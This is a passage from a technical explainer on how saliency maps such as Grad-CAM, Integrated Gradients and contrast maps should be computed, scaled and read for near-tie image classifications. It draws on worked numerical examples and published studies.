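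Subtracting one logit's gradient map from the other's has to come before taking absolute values, removing negative values or rescaling the colours. If brightening a pixel raises one logit at a rate of 2 and lowers the other at the same rate, the margin changes at a rate of 4. But maps of absolute values both have a 2 at that pixel, so subtracting them gives 0. Removing negative values after the subtraction also hides the evidence for the other class. In the dog example, only the ear would remain, and a reader would not learn that the muzzle favours the other breed.

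### The gradient of a probability

Explaining the probability of a class also brings in its rivals. To see how, start with the logarithm of the softmax formula:

$$\ln P_c=S_c-\ln\sum_k e^{S_k}$$

The derivative of the last term with respect to a logit $S_k$ is $P_k$. Taking the gradient of both sides with respect to the image therefore gives

$$\frac{\nabla P_c}{P_c}=\nabla S_c-\sum_k P_k\nabla S_k$$

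The sum includes class $c$ itself. Moving that term out of the sum leaves $(1-P_c)\nabla S_c$ for the target class, and dividing the remaining terms by $1-P_c$ gives

$$\nabla P_c=P_c(1-P_c)\Big(\nabla S_c-\sum_{k\ne c}w_k\nabla S_k\Big),\qquad w_k=\frac{P_k}{1-P_c}$$

The weights $w_k$ add up to one, so the gradient of the probability is the target's logit gradient minus a weighted average of its rivals' gradients, all multiplied by $P_c(1-P_c)$. With two classes, the rival's weight is 1, and the expression in brackets is the gradient of the margin. An input that changes every logit at the same rate therefore has no effect on the probability, however large that rate is, as Lerma and Lucas (2023) point out in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*. The body in the dog example is such an input.

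The factor $P_c(1-P_c)$ is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99. It is the same for every pixel, so it scales the map without changing its pattern. On very confident predictions, it can become too small for the computer to handle. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) shows an image of an axolotl to which a network assigns a probability above $1-10^{-15}$. Grad-CAM highlights the axolotl when it explains the logit but not when it explains the probability. This problem is a common reason for preferring logits, but it hardly applies to a two-way tie, where the factor is close to its maximum.

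Cai proves that the Grad-CAM map of a probability, before negative values are removed, is a weighted sum of the differences between the target's class map and each other class map. In a photograph of a boxer dog and a cat, the class map for "tiger cat" also highlights the dog, but the probability map doesn't.

To get the benefits of both scores, Cai proposes explaining $S_c+\ln P_c$, called ReST. Its map is the class map plus a contrast term, so it does not vanish at high confidence. Near a boundary, the class map restores the shared evidence. In the dog example, the formula gives the body 4.0, the ear 1.38 and the muzzle −0.03. The body is again the brightest part, and the muzzle has almost disappeared, even though it nearly changed the prediction.

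Lerma and Lucas also suggest using the log-probability alone. In their preliminary tests, its maps seldom looked different from the probability's because, as derived above, the gradient of $\ln P_c$ at a single image is the gradient of $P_c$ divided by a single number, $P_c$, so the patterns are identical. Lerma and Lucas did see a difference with a version of Grad-CAM that sums gradients along a path from a baseline, because $P_c$ changes along the path.

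For the same reason, an Integrated Gradients map of a probability is not a substitute for a map of the margin. The contributions to the probability add up to its change between the baseline and the image, and the parts of the path where the probability changes fastest count the most. The contributions to $S_a-S_b$ add up to the change in the margin, so a user who wants to explain a margin of 0.1 needs the map of $S_a-S_b$.

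### Adding the same function to every logit

The softmax function ignores anything that all the logits have in common. If $g(x)$ is any function of the image, then

$$\frac{e^{S_c(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)+g(x)}}=\frac{e^{g(x)}e^{S_c(x)}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}}=P_c(x)$$

so adding $g$ to every logit leaves every probability unchanged on every image. The gradient of each logit, however, changes by $\nabla g$. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that the gradient of a single logit can take almost any form without any change in what the model predicts, and advise against using it to interpret a classifier. In a contrast map $g$ cancels, because it raises both logits equally.

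Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, did this with VGG19, a convolutional network trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object. They summed the activations in the upper left corner of the last pooling layer over all the channels, multiplied the total by 10 and added the result to every logit. The altered network gives the same probabilities as the original. Its Grad-CAM maps for individual logits moved to the upper left corner of the image, whether the logit was for a soccer ball, a maze or a dog, but its maps for the probabilities did not move.

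Further training would not repair the altered network, because training adjusts a network according to its errors, and the added term doesn't change the probabilities from which those errors are calculated. Lerma and Lucas infer that ordinary training might also produce networks with the same probabilities and different class maps. Their demonstration uses a deliberate change and a few example pictures, so it shows that a class map can be badly wrong about a decision, but not how often this happens.

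Class maps of ordinary networks usually highlight recognisable objects, and Srinivas and Fleuret tried to explain why. A logit can be read, up to a constant, as the log-probability of an image among all images of its class. The gradient then shows which pixel changes would make the image more typical of the class. Srinivas and Fleuret suspected that class maps look sensible when this implicit model of typical images is roughly right.

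They tested the idea on an 18-layer network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes. One version had an extra training goal that improved the hidden model, another had a goal that made it worse, and a third was trained to keep its gradients small. They then replaced the pixels that each version's gradients rated least important. Accuracy held up best with gradients from the improved and small-gradient versions, and worst with those from the worsened version. The ordering was the same when they used each version's gradients to choose pixels for the ordinary network. The result supports the view that a class map reflects what the network associates with a class, which differs from what separates that class from its rival.

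Contrast maps can still be manipulated. Srinivas and Fleuret also consider adding a small, rapid oscillation, $\varepsilon\sin(\omega x)$, to the training loss. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $\omega=10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its derivative can change by 10. A similar oscillation in one logit would disturb the gradient of the margin in the same way, because a contrast map removes only what the classes share.

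### When there is only one logit

The shift argument doesn't apply to a classifier with a single sigmoid output, because there is no second logit to receive the same addition. Adding $g(x)$ to the only logit changes the probability. That logit already represents a contrast between yes and no. *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) shows that, for linear models, the weights of one sigmoid output play the same role as the difference between the weights of two softmax outputs. Some yes-or-no classifiers have two softmax outputs, and for those the user needs to explain the difference between them.

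The same holds for each finding of a chest X-ray model that uses sigmoid outputs. A finding's margin is its logit minus a constant, and the constant has zero gradient, so the logit and the margin have the same map. The model classifies each finding separately, so the difference between two findings' logits does not correspond to any of its decisions.

The threshold can still make the signs confusing. In the earlier positive call for pneumothorax, the logit was −2.8 and the threshold was −2.9. If a black baseline image has a logit of −2.0, the contributions from Integrated Gradients add up to −0.8, so the map is negative overall even though the call is positive. The image's logit is lower than the baseline's but still above the threshold.

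### Weighting more than one rival

With several classes, someone has to decide which rivals to subtract and how much each should count. Wang and Wang compare three rules:

- Mean contrast subtracts the average of all the other class maps.
- Max contrast subtracts only the map of the runner-up.
- Weighted contrast subtracts every other class map, weighted by the softmax of the remaining logits.

These last weights equal the $w_k$ in the gradient of the probability. For gradient maps, and for Grad-CAM with negative values kept, weighted contrast therefore has the same pattern as the map of the probability. A user can produce this pattern in one pass by explaining $P_c$ instead of computing a map for each class.

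The runner-up's weight depends on whether the margin is small because two classes stand out or because no class does. In the earlier 1,000-class example, top logits of 9 and 8.9 give the runner-up a weight of 0.88, and the other 998 classes share 0.12. Weighted contrast is then close to a direct comparison of the two leaders. With top logits of 0.3 and 0.2, the runner-up's weight is only about 0.001, so the map of the probability compares the top class almost entirely with the other 998 classes. In that case, only an explicit $S_a-S_b$ score describes the choice between the two leaders. Mean contrast has this problem on every image because it gives each rival in a 1,000-class model a weight of 1/999.

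Wang and Wang illustrate the difference with a photograph of a black-footed albatross. A network gave the correct species a probability of 0.221 and the northern fulmar 0.731, a logit margin of about 1.2. The Grad-CAM class maps for both species highlighted the bird. Wang and Wang then blurred the pixels marked as evidence against "albatross", which should have made that label more probable. When they used the class map to choose the pixels, the albatross's probability fell below 0.05. When they used the weighted contrast map, it rose to 0.835.

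Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiments with their own code. In the main experiment, they trained VGG-16, a slightly smaller relative of VGG19, on photographs of 200 bird species, and used only images whose runner-up class had a probability above 0.1. The winner's probability was therefore always below 0.9 and the margin below 2.2, which makes the experiment unusually relevant to close calls.

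They computed signed Grad-CAM maps for the two leading classes, kept only the image regions with positive values and blurred the rest. They repeated this with the negative regions, altering the same number of pixels each time. They measured the relative probability, which is a class's share of the probability when only the top two classes count. Keeping a class's positive regions should raise that class's share, and keeping its negative regions should lower it.

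| Grad-CAM regions kept | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image, unaltered | 0.712 | 0.288 |
| Positive regions of the class map | 0.747 | 0.461 |
| Positive regions of the contrast map | 0.858 | 0.759 |
| Negative regions of the class map | 0.428 | 0.402 |
| Negative regions of the contrast map | 0.271 | 0.199 |

The contrast map improves on the class map most for the runner-up. Keeping only the contrast map's positive regions raised the runner-up's average relative probability from 0.288 to 0.759, while keeping only the class map's positive regions raised it to 0.461, still short of a tie. The negative regions of the runner-up's class map are misleading, because keeping only those regions also raised its relative probability, to 0.402. Replacing the blur with zeros or the average colour gave nearly the same results.

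The test favours the contrast map in one respect, because the relative probability depends only on the difference between the two logits, which is what a contrast map is designed to explain. A test that measured only the runner-up's logit could turn out differently, and another of the reproduced experiments suggests that it would. Eriksson and colleagues slightly changed the pixels in the direction given by each kind of gradient, across nine networks. Following the ordinary logit gradient or mean contrast raised the target's logit, while following max or weighted contrast raised the target's probability and the accuracy.

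Eriksson and colleagues couldn't reproduce the appearance of the maps. Wang and Wang reported that ordinary class maps have much larger positive than negative areas, but Eriksson and colleagues found the opposite in all the Grad-CAM examples they displayed. They suspect a difference in the drawing procedure, which Wang and Wang don't describe. The mean contrast map looked almost exactly like the ordinary class map, as expected given its tiny weights. With FullGrad, a method that also counts the network's constant terms, the adapted contrast map was entirely negative until they rescaled it. Rescaling that shifts the zero point can turn negative evidence into positive colour, so a contrast map whose signs depend on it doesn't reliably show which class a region favours.

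### Asking why one class rather than another

A user may want to know why the network predicted class P rather than a particular alternative, Q. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) adapts Grad-CAM to produce maps for this question. It replaces the logit's gradient with the gradient of the loss, or penalty, that the network would receive in training if Q were the correct label. In a two-class model, this gradient equals the gradient of $S_P-S_Q$ multiplied by the probability of P, so the map has the same pattern as a contrast map.

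The map for "spoonbill rather than flamingo" highlights the bird's neck, which is longer and S-shaped in flamingos, while the ordinary map for "spoonbill" covers the body. The map for "bull mastiff rather than boxer" highlights the dog's snout, and the map for "convertible rather than coupé" highlights the car's roof. These are plausible differences, but the examples don't establish that the network relies on them.

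An image in a 1,000-class model has 999 possible contrasts, and Prabhushankar and colleagues report that most of them look the same. For example, the dog's face distinguishes a bull mastiff from both a golf ball and a minibus. The choice of contrast class Q makes a visible difference mainly among similar classes, which often include the runner-up when the input is near a decision boundary. If the third class scores nearly as high as the second, a separate map for each is easier to read than a weighted mixture, since a region could favour the winner over one rival but favour the other rival over the winner.

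If Q is the predicted class itself, the map shows what reduces the network's confidence in that class. In a picture of a bull mastiff and a cat, it highlights the cat. By the formula for the probability, this map is the weighted contrast map with its signs reversed.

In the later paper *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) construct such maps by altering the image instead of using gradients at a single point. In their user study, people were significantly more confident with these maps than with standard ones. This is a mixed result for borderline inputs, where the model's prediction gives little reason for confidence.

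### How much the leading classes' maps overlap

The dog example assumes that the class maps of the two leading classes look alike. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) measured how often this happens in real networks. For each image, they made one map for the top class and one for the runner-up, marked the brightest 5% of pixels in each, and calculated what share of the marked pixels the two maps had in common. Two random selections of this size would share 5% on average.

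Williamson and colleagues drew 1,000 validation images at random for each model and dataset, and kept those that the model classified correctly. They then tested the null hypothesis that the median overlap is at least 50%. Rejecting it means that the two maps usually share less than half of their brightest pixels. The table gives the results at a significance level of 0.05 for networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It lists DenseNet twice because they tried two of its layers.

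| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet, last convolution | DenseNet, last normalisation layer | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | not rejected | rejected | not rejected | not rejected | not rejected |
| AblationCAM | not rejected | rejected | not rejected | not rejected | not rejected |
| LayerCAM | rejected | rejected | not rejected | not rejected | not rejected |
| Grad-CAM++ | rejected | rejected | not rejected | not rejected | rejected |
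| ScoreCAM | rejected | rejected | rejected | rejected | not rejected |
| CASE | rejected | rejected | rejected | rejected | rejected |

The first five methods are Grad-CAM and variants of it that weight the feature maps differently. To pass, a method had to show an overlap below 50%, and four of the five failed on ResNet. The layer mattered as much as the network. All five passed on DenseNet's last convolutional layer, but only ScoreCAM passed on the normalisation layer near the end of that network. Williamson and colleagues link this to the number of active channels, which averages fewer than 20 per class in the convolutional layer and about 1,050 in the normalisation layer. When few channels are active, different classes are more likely to depend on different channels.

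Failing to reject the null hypothesis doesn't show that two maps share more than half of their brightest pixels, let alone that they are identical, although many of the p-values in this experiment were close to 1, which does point to a high overlap. Rejecting it doesn't show that the maps differ much either, because a median overlap of 45% could be enough for rejection. The measure is also coarse, since the last layer of a typical ResNet is a 7 by 7 grid and 5% of the image covers about two and a half cells. Two maps that peak in the same cell therefore overlap heavily even when they differ elsewhere.

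The images also weren't selected for small margins. The network classified all of them correctly, and many of the runner-up classes probably had very low probabilities. It's still unclear whether maps overlap more or less when the top two classes are nearly tied. They might overlap more if the classes are similar breeds and the image shows one animal, and less if the image contains two objects.

CASE, the sixth method, is the one that Williamson and colleagues propose. It takes the gradients of the three classes that the model most often confuses with the target, averages them to get $\bar\gamma$, and removes from the target's gradient $\gamma$ everything that points in the same direction:

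$$\gamma^{\perp}=\gamma-\frac{\gamma\cdot\bar\gamma}{\|\bar\gamma\|^2}\,\bar\gamma$$

If the contributions in the dog example are treated as gradients and class 2 is the only rival, CASE gives 0.13 for the body, 0.81 for the ear and −0.67 for the muzzle. This is almost the same as the contrast map, but the two can differ more in other cases. If every part of an image contributed 20% more to the rival than to the target, a contrast map would show the whole object counting against the target, while CASE would show nothing. CASE also chooses its rivals from the model's past errors, which may not include the runner-up for a given image, so it makes sense to check that they do when the input is borderline.

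### Benchmarks that compare logits with probabilities

A benchmark can compare scores more directly if its designers know which pixels caused the prediction. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) trained a network to give a chosen label whenever a certain pattern, called a trigger, appears in the image. The trigger causes that prediction, so a good map should highlight it. They measured how much of the trigger each map highlighted, and whether restoring the highlighted pixels to their values before the trigger was added stopped the network from giving the chosen label.

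The better score depended on the method. Grad-CAM and a related method tended to do better with probabilities, while methods based on Integrated Gradients did better with logits. Results for plain gradient methods varied by dataset when the outcome was the label. Both plain gradient and Integrated Gradients methods located more of the trigger with logits. The differences shrank as the number of classes grew. Yang and colleagues also tried Wang and Wang's contrastive score, which performed about as well as the best choice for Integrated Gradients methods but worse than the best choice for plain gradient methods.

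These results don't show which score to use near a boundary. A successful trigger tends to push the prediction well into the chosen class, where the gradient of the probability is small. The trigger is also evidence for only one class, so little shared evidence can appear in a class map. A borderline image often has a larger probability gradient and more evidence shared between classes. The benchmark does show that a ranking of methods made with one score may not hold for another.

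It is therefore worth checking which score a program explains. Wang and Wang note that image classifiers built with the software library PyTorch usually leave out the softmax step, so tools that take the model's output as their score explain logits by default. Lerma and Lucas, however, found Grad-CAM programs that explain probabilities, although the original method uses logits. Two maps labeled "Grad-CAM" may thus explain different scores for the same image.

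### What class maps still contribute

A contrast map can't distinguish a region that strongly supports both classes from one that supports neither. In the dog example, the body gets a value of 0, as would an empty patch of wall. The two class maps show the difference, with 4.0 on the body and nothing on the wall. They can therefore help show whether a margin is small because evidence conflicts or because it is missing. This distinction is needed for Wang and Vasconcelos's deliberative explanations, which identify regions where the maps of two classes are both bright.

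Shared evidence also matters to the prediction when there are more than two classes. If the dog classifier has ten further classes, each with a logit of 0, the two breeds have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.46. Removing the body lowers these to 0.22 and 0.20. The body doesn't help decide between the breeds, but it is most of the reason the network chose a dog of either breed over the other ten classes.

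Williamson and colleagues found signs of this trade-off on VGG. Covering the 5% of the image that the heatmap marked brightest lowered the predicted class's probability by an average of 0.132 with CASE, 0.147 with ScoreCAM and 0.154 with LayerCAM. Neither ScoreCAM nor LayerCAM had passed the overlap test on that network. The researchers suggest that regions common to several classes can affect the model's confidence more than the regions that distinguish those classes. On the other three networks, no method lowered the probability significantly more than CASE did.

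For a close call between two softmax classes, the most informative display is a signed map of $S_a-S_b$, the contrast map, next to the two class maps. All three need the same colour scale, so that 4.0 on the body looks stronger than 0.8 on the ear. The contrast map shows what favours one class over the other, and the class maps show the evidence shared by both classes, which the subtraction removes. The contrast map's caption should name both classes because the map depends on which two are compared. If a small change to the image brings a different class into second place, the contrast map can change completely while the top class's map stays nearly the same.

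## What a bright region measures and what colour scaling hides

Once the user has chosen a score, a region's colour still depends on the quantity the method computes and on how the software converts numbers to colours. The same red can represent different quantities in two maps of the same margin, and a clear prediction and a near tie can produce identical pictures.

### What a high value means in each method

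The table gives the meaning of a raw value of +2, before any rescaling, when the map explains the margin $S_a-S_b$.

| Method | Meaning of +2 |
|---|---|
| Signed gradient | Raising the pixel value by a tiny amount raises the margin by twice that amount |
| Integrated Gradients | The pixel's change from its baseline value to its actual value accounts for 2 logits of the change in the margin |
| Grad-CAM | The feature responses in this cell, each multiplied by its weight, add up to 2 |
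| Occlusion | Covering this patch lowers the margin by 2 |

None of these values is the probability that an object is present, but people can easily mistake them for probabilities after normalisation, when they run from 0 to 1. A normalised value of 0.9 is 90% of the highest value in that image, and that highest value may be tiny.

*The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) also describes signal methods, such as Guided Backpropagation, which isolate the input patterns that excite neurons in the higher layers. A bright line on such a map marks a pattern that the network responds to, but its brightness doesn't measure how much the score would change if that pattern were removed.

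The methods can disagree completely about a region. Suppose a network classifies an image as a face if at least one eye is visible, with the score $S=\min(x_1+x_2,\,1)$, where $x_1$ is 1 if the left eye is visible and 0 if hidden, and $x_2$ is defined the same way for the right eye. In an image with both eyes visible, the score is 1.

- The gradient is 0 at both eyes, because a small change to either leaves the score at 1.
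- Covering one eye also gives 0, since the other eye is enough. Covering both gives 1.
- Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives each eye 0.5. The score rises over the first half of the path and stays flat after that.
- Grad-CAM is blank if the score levels off after the layer that the map uses, because the weights are then 0.

A region can be dark because the network also gets the same evidence from elsewhere in the input. For a borderline input, a dark area on a gradient or occlusion map is therefore weak evidence that the network ignored what is there.

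### From Grad-CAM values to a picture

Grad-CAM software usually changes the values several times before displaying them. For example, a network's last convolutional layer might have two 2-by-2 feature maps. The first has a response of 2.0 in its top left cell, the second has a response of 1.4 in its top right cell, and all other responses are 0. The user wants to explain $S_a-S_b$, whose average derivatives are 0.4 for the first map and −0.5 for the second.

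1. **Weighting.** The software multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds the results. The top left cell gets $0.4\times2.0=+0.8$, the top right cell gets $-0.5\times1.4=-0.7$, and the bottom cells get 0.
2. **Removal of negative values.** The −0.7 becomes 0.
3. **Upsampling.** The software enlarges the grid to the size of the image and fills in the values between the cell centres. Halfway between the two top cells, the value is 0.4.
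4. **Normalisation.** The software divides every value by the largest, so 0.8 becomes 1.
5. **Colouring.** A colour scale turns 1 into the strongest colour, often red, and 0 into the weakest, often blue. The software then blends the result with the photograph.

In networks that average each feature map over all positions and then take a weighted sum, the signed cell values from the first step add up to the score, apart from a constant. If the constant is 0 here, the margin is $0.8-0.7=0.1$. In other networks the sum need not match the margin, which is a reason to print the margin separately.

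The order in which the software removes negative values and enlarges the map affects the outline of the bright patch. If it enlarged the signed values first, the colour would change from positive to negative about 53% of the way from the left cell to the right. Because it removes the negative value first, positive colour extends to the centre of the right cell, which supports the other class. On a 14 by 14 grid over an image 224 pixels wide, neighbouring cell centres are 16 pixels apart, so this alone can shift the patch's edge by several pixels.

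Suppose the first feature map has a response of 20 instead of 2.0 in another image. The signed values are then +8.0 and −0.7. The table compares the two images for a classifier with only two classes.

| | Close call | Clear call |
|---|---|---|
| Signed values | +0.8, −0.7 | +8.0, −0.7 |
| Margin | 0.1 | 7.3 |
| Probability of the top class | about 0.525 | about 0.999 |
| After removal of negatives | 0.8, 0 | 8.0, 0 |
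| After division by the maximum | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

Both pictures show only one region, at full brightness. The maps explain the margin, but the pictures don't show its size.

If only one of the changes is undone, maps with different margins can still look the same. If the software keeps the negative values but still divides by the maximum, the maps become (+1, −0.875) and (+1, −0.0875), which look different, but (+0.8, −0.7) and (+8.0, −7.0) still look the same, with margins of 0.1 and 1. If the software removes the negative values but uses a common scale, (+8.0, −0.7) looks the same as (+8.0, −7.9), whose margin is 0.1.

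Some programs normalise a map by subtracting its smallest value and dividing by the range. On a signed map, this moves the zero point, to 0.47 for the close call and 0.08 for the clear call. The bottom cells of the grid have no effect on the margin in either image, but they get a colour near the middle of the scale in the close call and almost the weakest colour in the clear call.

### Signed maps on a fixed scale

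A signed contrast map is safest to read when zero is a neutral colour such as white, every image uses the same colour range, and the margin is printed beside the map. The reader can then see how much evidence favours the rival class and how strong the evidence is overall. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, use a medical example to argue for keeping the signs. If a model separates healthy people from Alzheimer's patients partly by the volume of the hippocampus, a doctor needs the sign to know which diagnosis a larger volume favours.

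This display is harder to read. On a scale from −8 to +8, a value of 0.8 gets only a tenth of the full colour, so the close call looks almost blank. Two colours with white between them also show up poorly over a colour photograph, so the map may have to go next to the image. One extreme value can widen the scale so much that most maps look faint. An engineer can limit this by setting the range from a collection of ordinary images, for example so that 99% of the values fit, and marking the cells that exceed it. The engineer can also print a second copy of the map, rescaled to use the full colour range, with its maximum value in the caption.

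Each model, method and score needs its own colour range. For instance, dividing all the logits by 2 to calibrate a model also halves the values on its contrast maps.

The master's thesis *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods* (Sakowicz, 2022) shows one set of maps on both kinds of scale. The maps come from a version of RISE, an occlusion method that hides random parts of an image many times and averages the results. Sakowicz divided a picture of several goldfish into irregular cells, with each fish in its own cell, and then added borders that cut through the fish that was brightest on the map. A different fish then became the brightest. After a cut through that one, the brightest cell was again part of the first fish.

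When each map has its own colour scale, all three have a conspicuous bright cell. On a common scale, the third map looks almost empty because the network was less confident about the pieces than about whole fish. The common scale reveals this drop in confidence, but someone who saw only the third map might conclude that the picture contains nothing important. A map can be faint because of the method's settings or because the evidence in the image is weak.

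### What Integrated Gradients values add up to

For an Integrated Gradients map of the margin, completeness means that

$$\sum_i R_i=m(x)-m(x')$$

If the image $x$ has a margin of 0.1 and a black baseline $x'$ has a margin of −2, the contributions add up to 2.1. The network favours class $b$ on the black image and slightly favours class $a$ on $x$, and the map divides up the whole change between the two margins. Of this total, 2.0 raises the margin to zero, the decision boundary, and only 0.1 takes it beyond, but the map doesn't show which part of the evidence decided the classification.

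The total alone doesn't show how close the prediction is to the decision boundary. If the black image had a margin of 1.9 for another pair of classes, an image with a clear margin of 4 would also have contributions that add up to 2.1. Kindermans and colleagues describe completeness more loosely, as contributions that roughly add up to the output, but this is true only if the baseline's score is close to zero.

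Numerical error from the limited number of steps along the path also matters more when the margin is small. An error of 0.05 in the total is about 2% of 2.1 but half of the margin. Comparing the sum of the map with $m(x)-m(x')$ is a quick way to check whether there are enough steps.

### Neutral baselines

If the baseline's margin is 0, the contributions add up to the image's own margin. Such a baseline lies on the decision boundary, so it is neutral between the two classes. A black image may not be neutral, because a network can assign it to a class with high confidence.

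Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (*A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, 2020) look for neutral baselines in multilayer perceptrons, networks in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. Shapley values divide a prediction among the inputs by averaging each input's effect over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. This also requires a baseline for missing inputs. To find one, Izzo and colleagues copy each unit so that every copy feeds only one unit in the next layer. They then treat each copy as a separate single-layer network and work backwards from the output, finding neutral values at every step.

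This gives one baseline for each copy in the first hidden layer, and the method uses all of them together. A network with hidden layers of 100 and 50 units and one output would need 5,000 baselines, so the approach would become unwieldy for large networks. Morasso and colleagues incorrectly describe the method as limited to a single layer.

Requiring a neutral baseline doesn't determine a unique heatmap, because the boundary contains many possible baselines. For example, if the margin is $m=x_1+x_2-1$, the input (0.6, 0.5) has a margin of 0.1, and all three baselines in the table are exactly on the boundary.

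| Baseline | Contribution of $x_1$ | Contribution of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | +0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| (1, 0) | −0.4 | +0.5 | 0.1 |
| (0, 1) | +0.6 | −0.5 | 0.1 |

For the same model and input, a feature can count for the class, against it or not at all, and the contributions add up to the margin in every case.

Morasso and colleagues also require the baseline to resemble the training data and to be the nearest such point on the boundary to the input. A long path may cross the boundary several times and combine gradients that point in different directions. In their test with two features, a boundary baseline among the training examples gave both features positive contributions, while one outside the data gave one feature a positive contribution and the other a negative one.

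The search for boundary points starts at an example and moves towards randomly chosen examples of whichever class has the lower probability, taking smaller steps as the probability approaches 0.5. The tests all use synthetic two-class data. The most image-like set consists of 2,500 simulated brain views, each with 5,290 pixels, of which 53 carry class information. With photographs, moving in a straight line between two examples blends them like a double exposure, and the result may be on the boundary without resembling any training image.

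The way a program stores pixel values can also alter the map. Kindermans and colleagues took a network trained on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1 and made a copy that takes values from −1 to 0. They adjusted the biases in the copy's first layer to cancel the shift, so both networks gave the same predictions and the same gradient maps. Gradient times input gave different maps for the two networks, and so did Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, because zero means black in the original encoding and white in the new one. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gave the same map for both.

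A black baseline failed in another version of the experiment. Kindermans and colleagues added a fixed checkerboard to every image and again corrected the first layer to cancel it. The predictions stayed the same, but the checkerboard appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps for every baseline they tried. The baseline didn't contain the checkerboard, so it counted as part of the difference between the image and the baseline. A caption should describe what the baseline looks like, such as "black", as well as give its numerical value.

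### Bright regions without class information

A network may need a region only to correct its reading of another one. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two measurements of brain activity:

$$x_1=s+d,\qquad x_2=d$$

Here $s$ is the signal that distinguishes the classes, and $d$ is a disturbance such as the heartbeat. The second measurement, $x_2$, contains no information about the class. Yet the best linear rule, $x_1-x_2=s$, gives both measurements weights of the same size, because subtracting $x_2$ removes the disturbance. Statisticians call a variable like $x_2$ a suppressor.

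A suppressor can even have the larger weight. In another of their examples, the informative channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and the uninformative one 0.04. The best combination of the two reaches 0.92, and it weights the uninformative channel twice as heavily.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) suggests that lighting, weather and objects that partly hide the target could act as suppressors in images. For example, a network might use a patch of wall to estimate how strong the light is, and so what colour a dog's coat is, even though the wall is equally common with either breed.

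This makes close calls harder to interpret. Suppose the signal is 0.1 and the disturbance is 4.9, so $x_1=5.0$ and $x_2=4.9$. The margin is 0.1, and gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion with a baseline of zero all give contributions of +5.0 and −4.9. A map would show the same values if one region strongly supported the first class and another strongly supported its rival. Large positive and negative values that nearly cancel therefore don't prove that the evidence conflicts.

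Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the weights for a more general case. The two features contain noise with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation of $c$, and only the first feature depends on the class. The best linear classifier then has weights in the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}=-\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}$$

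The suppressor's weight, $w_2$, is zero only if the noise is uncorrelated. With the variances used in the plots, 0.8 and 0.5, a correlation of 0.8 makes the two weights almost equal in size. Setting $w_2$ to zero increases the average error, so a test that removes features would appear to confirm that the suppressor is important.

Whether such a map is wrong depends on the question it is used to answer. In the example with a margin of 0.1, raising $x_2$ alone by 0.2 flips the label, so the map correctly shows that the output depends on $x_2$. But if the disturbance grows, $x_1$ and $x_2$ rise together and the margin stays at 0.1. Likewise, painting over the wall could change the prediction even though brighter sunshine would not. The map therefore doesn't show that the wall distinguishes the breeds.

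*Explainable AI needs formalization* lists the gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation among the affected methods, but not Grad-CAM. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), a benchmark on artificial linear data, also found that many popular methods performed poorly when suppressors were present.

For linear models, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues propose replacing each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the first example the output is $s$, which is unrelated to $d$, so $x_2$ gets 0. This method requires a set of inputs, because you can't tell from a single image which features vary together. It also produces one set of values for the whole model, so it can't explain why a particular image is borderline.

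### Conspicuous regions

Some regions may be bright mainly because they stand out in the picture. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 4,800 photographs of each, in three versions that differed in how many images had a pale, translucent watermark. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it was a clue to the class. In the balanced version, half of each class had it, and in the third version no training image did.

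The confounded networks did use the watermark as a clue. They ranked a random dog above a random cat 92% of the time on similar test images, but only 79% when the watermark was equally common in both classes. The balanced networks scored about 89% on all the test sets.

Clark and colleagues then made maps with five methods, including Integrated Gradients and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. When the watermark was present, its area was on average about twice as bright as the whole image, whichever training set the network had used. Without the watermark, the same area had about average brightness. The presence of the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the area's relative brightness. The difference between confounded and balanced training explained only 2% to 3%, so the maps barely distinguished the networks that relied on the watermark from those that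 had learned not to rely on it.

Reversing the encoding, so that high numbers meant dark pixels, left the pictures and the networks' accuracy essentially unchanged. But two of the methods then assigned less importance to the watermarked area than to the same area without a watermark, as did Integrated Gradients for the confounded and balanced networks. This fits the results of Kindermans and colleagues, because methods that multiply by the pixel value or its distance from a baseline favour pixels that the encoding places far from zero.

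The maps in this experiment used absolute values, so they could have hidden a difference in sign between the networks. Some of the brightness may also reflect a real effect of the watermark on the output, because networks trained without the watermark became less accurate when it appeared. This doesn't explain the brightness for the balanced networks, whose accuracy hardly changed. Clark and colleagues didn't test Grad-CAM or occlusion, or select images by margin.

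### How softmax shifts occlusion values

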